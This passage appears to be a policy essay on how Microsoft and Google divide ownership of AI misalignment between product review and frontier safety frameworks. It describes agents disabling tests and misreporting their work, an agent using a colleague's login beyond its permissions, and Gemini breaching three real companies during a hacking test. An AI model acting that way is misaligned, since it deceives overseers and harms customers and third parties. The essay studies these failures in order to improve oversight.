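If Google supplies only the model and another firm builds the agent, Google's application reviewers might never see the agent. The other firm would be responsible for testing it, even though the tendency to cheat may have come from Google's training. Microsoft faces the same problem when it supplies models to outside developers. Its frontier framework addresses part of this problem by requiring written guidance for fully assessed models.

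### A later version that takes extra access

Suppose the company now updates the agent. The customer has locked some settings that the new version needs to change to make the test pass. The agent finds a login belonging to one of her colleagues and uses it without permission.

This failure has a much clearer owner at Microsoft. Engineers must look for permission escalation, and the security rules cover agents' identities, permissions and logs. The Bug Bar cases include a category for elevation of privilege, which accounted for 5.6% of the 2025 total. The evidence would be a log showing that the agent acted outside its permissions. Microsoft also has written response plans for 13 kinds of AI incident, which its security, product and legal teams follow together.

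Copilot Cowork, like IBM's agents, operates with its user's permissions. If the customer were an administrator, a similar agent could use her permissions to unlock the settings, and the log would contain no forbidden actions.

Under its frontier framework, Microsoft repeats its deeper assessment if a deployed model's "risk profile" changes materially. A new tendency to take access might count, but Microsoft's examples are about fine-tuning. Even if it did count, the specialists would have no levels for loss of control to apply. Executives would see the case only if it led to a new release decision.

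Google's rule for later versions depends more explicitly on capability, since it requires a new assessment only if a version is materially more capable. A version that was more likely to take access but no more capable would not need one.

Suppose two versions of a model can both use a stray login, but the old one does so in one task in 10,000 and the new one in one task in 100. Over a million tasks, intrusions would rise from 100 to 10,000. A capability test would give the same result for both versions.

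Google says it considers propensities when it looks for new risks in general, so its researchers might notice the change anyway. If the model had already reached the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, Google could also consider the agent's past incidents in its periodic assessments of the remaining risk. But the framework does not require anyone to consider those incidents before the model reaches that level.

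The usual defence, that a less capable model can't do severe harm, is a poor reason not to count how often coding agents take access they were not given, though it is a good reason not to require a safety case for every agent. A record of small intrusions is also probably some of the best evidence about how a more capable successor will behave.

### Bing Chat and the test in India

Microsoft did not yet have a frontier framework in February 2023, when it launched Bing Chat, its first large test of a frontier model in a consumer product. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days, users published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

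The 2022 Responsible AI Standard covered the product, and Microsoft had tested it extensively. According to the statement Microsoft gave the British government later that year, the company and OpenAI attacked the model together, and specialists then tested the application in several rounds before a limited preview. Some of the specialists acted as users with no hostile intent.

The Bing team explained publicly that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and that the team had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for entertainment. It then limited conversation length. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such conversations were part of the learning process.

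This failure had an owner, who acted quickly. The chatbot's behaviour was misaligned in the ordinary sense, since neither Microsoft nor the columnist intended it to declare its love. But the public record doesn't show whether, before launch, testers tried long conversations or anyone saw this behaviour and accepted it. Microsoft has not published the product's Impact Assessment, which would have listed its intended uses.

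An alleged test in India raises a different problem, because Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. In June 2024, the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval.

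Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that small experiments had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft's earlier statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 could still be true, because that review could have come after the experiments.

The board's own rule should have applied, and the board had the authority to apply it. The available accounts don't establish whether someone decided that a small experiment was not a release or whether nobody raised the question. Either way, the line between testing and deploying a product was unclear enough that a frontier model reached the public without the agreed review.

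The case also complicates the argument for joining the two kinds of document. The board's review was closer to a single system than Microsoft's present arrangement. It covered "AI safety and alignment", and teams prepared the evidence using the Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately. But the experiment never went through the board's review, so the combined process had no effect on it.

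### The late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's dispute in 2025 was over when it published a model card, the document that normally summarises a model's tests and limits. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March and soon made it available to free users, but it did not publish the card until about three weeks after the release.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said the company had already tested the model's safety. Critics replied that a model open to the public was in effect released. Some also considered the first card too thin to be useful. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

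Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework covered the model's dangerous capabilities, while the promise to be open about the results was made in Seoul and in an earlier set of voluntary commitments in the United States. The product manager who had led the release answered for the delay. That is understandable, but the public did not hear from whoever was responsible for keeping the promise.

Google may have finished every required test before 25 March and written up the results afterwards, so the late card is not evidence that it tested the model late. The critics' strongest point was that outsiders had no way to check this at the time.

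Version 3.1 partly clarifies the problem by describing low-risk external deployments as small, private releases to particular groups, so a preview open to everyone would not qualify. It sets no deadline for publishing test results for a model that reached no threshold. Its disclosure section mainly covers telling governments about a model that has reached a critical level and poses a material risk that Google has not yet reduced.

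### Gemini enters three companies

In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking abilities. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator, Irregular, was running the exercise. It had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and the model had internet access that Irregular had not meant to give it. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the incident to the testing partner's misconfiguration.

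Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Google also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Google argued that this was not misalignment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Adkins said the model believed the websites were part of the test. Google said the model stopped each time before doing further damage, and that a public announcement was unnecessary because the safety checks had worked as intended. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that the company compared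 the episode to a bug bounty, in which a firm pays outsiders to find its weaknesses. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security firm Corridor, replied that models were exceeding their bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

Both sides have a point. Someone had told the model to break into a company, and it appears to have mistaken the target, which would make the failure mostly Irregular's. But in a bug bounty, the owner of a system normally invites people to look for weaknesses, and these companies had not invited anyone. A model that attacks a real business by mistake has caused harm even if its aims were what its developers intended.

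The model's decision to stop is better evidence of good alignment. In a similar test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after it suspected that it had reached real data. However, the accounts of what Gemini believed and why it stopped come from Google. The press reports don't include the full record of its actions or identify the companies or the version of Gemini.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework covered the ability this exercise measured, but it has no specific rule for containing a model while an outside firm tests it. Its safeguard rules mostly concern releases, the security of the weights and risky uses inside Google. Google might have treated Irregular's access as a low-risk deployment to trusted testers, but it has not said so.

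Google's responsible AI documents fit the case even less well, because no customer was using a product. The person who answered came from security engineering, which was sensible because the immediate problem was an intrusion. But the public statements don't name anyone who was responsible for deciding what the incident showed about the model.

Responsibility for the test itself was also unclear. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies it worked for had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so the two sides could have had different expectations. Irregular told the companies about the problem in late July, roughly two months after the Gemini intrusions. If Google first learned of the intrusions then, its monitoring had missed them. The public found out about seven weeks later.

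Under version 3.1, Google could use this incident as evidence about the model's propensities. But the framework requires an assessment in which that evidence might count only if the model has reached a relevant level, and it is not publicly known whether it has. Google's defence relied on the model's good behaviour, which the framework does not require anyone to measure below the threshold.

### What happens inside responsible AI teams

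Whether a product team catches a problem depends partly on its power to delay a launch and on what the company rewards. A few studies have examined this inside companies, mostly before frontier frameworks existed.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations about what helped or hindered their work. A common complaint was that fairness work was neglected because nobody was sure whose job it was. Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. The practitioners also described conflicts between what the company said it valued and what it rewarded individuals and teams for doing.

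The uncertainty over roles is the closest evidence that the split leaves failures nobody owns. It arose over fairness, even though several large companies already had principles, tools and specialists for it. Misleading reports from agents are a newer problem with fewer of these, so uncertainty over who is responsible for them may well be greater.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. They found three main obstacles: product launches took priority, ethical concerns were hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. Workers who raised problems often took a personal risk.

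A coding agent that disables tests is an unusually good example of the second obstacle. If the company measures how many tasks the agent completes, the cheating looks like success, and an employee who wants to delay the launch has to argue against an improving metric.

The third obstacle matters for a company with two documents because a tester and a product manager who know each other can share warnings that no rule requires them to share. A reorganisation may end that arrangement without anyone noticing that it existed.

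In March 2023, for example, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, but an earlier reorganisation had cut it to about seven. In a recording that Platformer obtained, a Microsoft vice president told the team that top executives were pushing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

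Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company, so the layoffs don't show that it abandoned the work. The layoffs came a month after Bing Chat's launch, but there is no evidence that a larger team would have prevented the chatbot's behaviour.

Written rules can help. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), several of them at Microsoft, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners said existing fairness work was improvised and depended on a few committed individuals. They thought a checklist could give those individuals more authority, as long as it fitted into the team's normal work and did not become a box-ticking exercise.

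None of these studies compares companies that have one document with companies that have two. Their samples are small, and people with strong views about their employers may have been more willing to take part. The studies support the narrower conclusion that a rule that depends on goodwill between teams is fragile, especially when following it would delay a launch.

### What the companies say

Microsoft replies that under its rebuilt Standard, teams that follow the core and scenario requirements for models "arrive at the same expectations defined in the Frontier Governance Framework". A team building a frontier model can therefore work through one set of requirements without having to find the Framework on its own.

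This is an improvement for any risk that the frontier framework defines. If the framework requires further review of a model with a high weapons score, the Standard should lead the team to the same review. But the link doesn't help where the framework sets no expectations. For loss of control, a team following the link would find a definition and a promise of research. For the disabled test, the team would have to rely on the unpublished rules for agents.

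Microsoft has also made it easier for teams to share information. It keeps a central catalogue of dozens of legal and policy risks, which matches the categories in the Bug Bar. Its internal tools combine test results and incident data so that product teams, governance staff and senior leaders can follow trends. The frontier framework lists incident monitoring among its sources for identifying new risks.

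These arrangements weaken the claim that separate documents must mean separate information. If 20 customers report that different agents disabled tests, someone at Microsoft could see the pattern. But it could be missed if staff classify some reports as coding errors, some as poor accuracy and some as "not a vulnerability". Microsoft's published categories for 2025 have no separate entry for an agent that misreports its actions.

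Microsoft's responsible AI work can also stop a release when a team sets a clear limit. The team behind Ask Microsoft, a web agent that answers customers' questions about products, runs automated tests of whether its answers are safe and supported by the sources, and halts deployment if the results fall below its quality bar. A team could likewise halt deployment of a coding agent that disables tests, without waiting for a frontier threshold to be reached.

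Google DeepMind replies that its framework complements Google's wider practices and that the framework's safeguards are "not exclusive" to models that might pose a severe risk. Google could therefore train a less capable model to report its actions honestly, or monitor what it does, even though the framework would not require either.

Google's statement that the two sets of practices complement each other answers the charge that it ignores everything below its thresholds. But an outsider still can't tell who would check the coding agent or what result would be good enough, because Google has published far less about its product reviews than about its frontier tests.

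### The case for two documents

Expertise is a strong reason for keeping the documents separate. Someone who can judge whether a model's advice would help make a nerve agent is unlikely to be the right person to judge whether a chatbot understands regional accents. Some of the weapons work also involves information that should not be widely shared within a company. A separate process lets a small group with the right knowledge and access do this work.

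Separate rules also keep attention on severe risks. These risks are rare, and a product team with a launch next month may spend its time on complaints it receives every day. A frontier framework requires someone to examine the rare risks even when no customer has complained.

The split also saves considerable work. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in a year. If a full frontier assessment took only ten days of a specialist's time, assessing them all would take about 25,000 days, or more than 110 specialists working all year. Most of that time would go to products that could never contribute to a catastrophe, such as a tool that drafts replies to questions about software licences. Microsoft makes this argument when it says its framework avoids "imposing requirements on less capable models" that its broader programme already governs.

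These are good arguments for different levels of testing but weaker ones for separate ownership. A hospital can have specialists for rare diseases and still give each patient one doctor who is responsible for catching anything the departments miss.

### The case for one

The main argument for a single document is that misalignment doesn't begin at a threshold. An agent that disables a customer's test and an agent that disables its developer's monitoring software may have the same tendency but different opportunities. At present, a product team is responsible for the first and frontier specialists for the second, so neither group automatically sees both. A single document could cover the behaviour from minor incidents to severe ones and require stronger safeguards as the possible harm increases.

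A single owner would also make it harder for each side to assume that the other was responsible. In the Gemini case, a security executive answered for the intrusion and an outside firm changed its tests, but the public never learned who had to reconsider the model. Someone responsible for alignment across all of Google's AI would at least have had to answer that question.

Shared incident data would improve the tests as well. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so their behaviour with ordinary customers is valuable evidence. A company with millions of users might collect more dishonest reports from its models in a week than its testers could produce in a year. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI introduced an incident reporting framework in September 2026 and disclosed six previously unreported examples of misalignment alongside it.

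However, a single document could easily make matters worse. If it applied the same rules to everything, product teams would face pages of irrelevant requirements and might treat them as a formality. If one executive owned every kind of failure, that person could neglect rare but severe risks to deal with the complaints that affect the most customers. And the test in India shows that a joint process doesn't protect anyone if a team can start an experiment without going through it.

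The case for two documents is convincing for weapons and large cyberattacks, where the necessary knowledge is specialised and most products pose no serious risk. It is much weaker for alignment, because everyday failures are evidence about severe ones. A company could keep both documents and close most of this gap by adding one rule. When staff confirmed that an agent had misreported its work or taken access it was not given, they would have to tell both the product team and the people who assess the underlying model, and a named person would have to decide whether other products needed checking.

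Such a rule would need a sensible threshold, since agents make many harmless mistakes. A company might report single cases that involve concealment or unauthorised access, and ordinary errors only when they form a pattern. Microsoft already seems to have most of the necessary tools, so the extra cost would probably be small. The complaint from the customer with the disabled test could then lead to a change in the model as well as a repair to her billing program.
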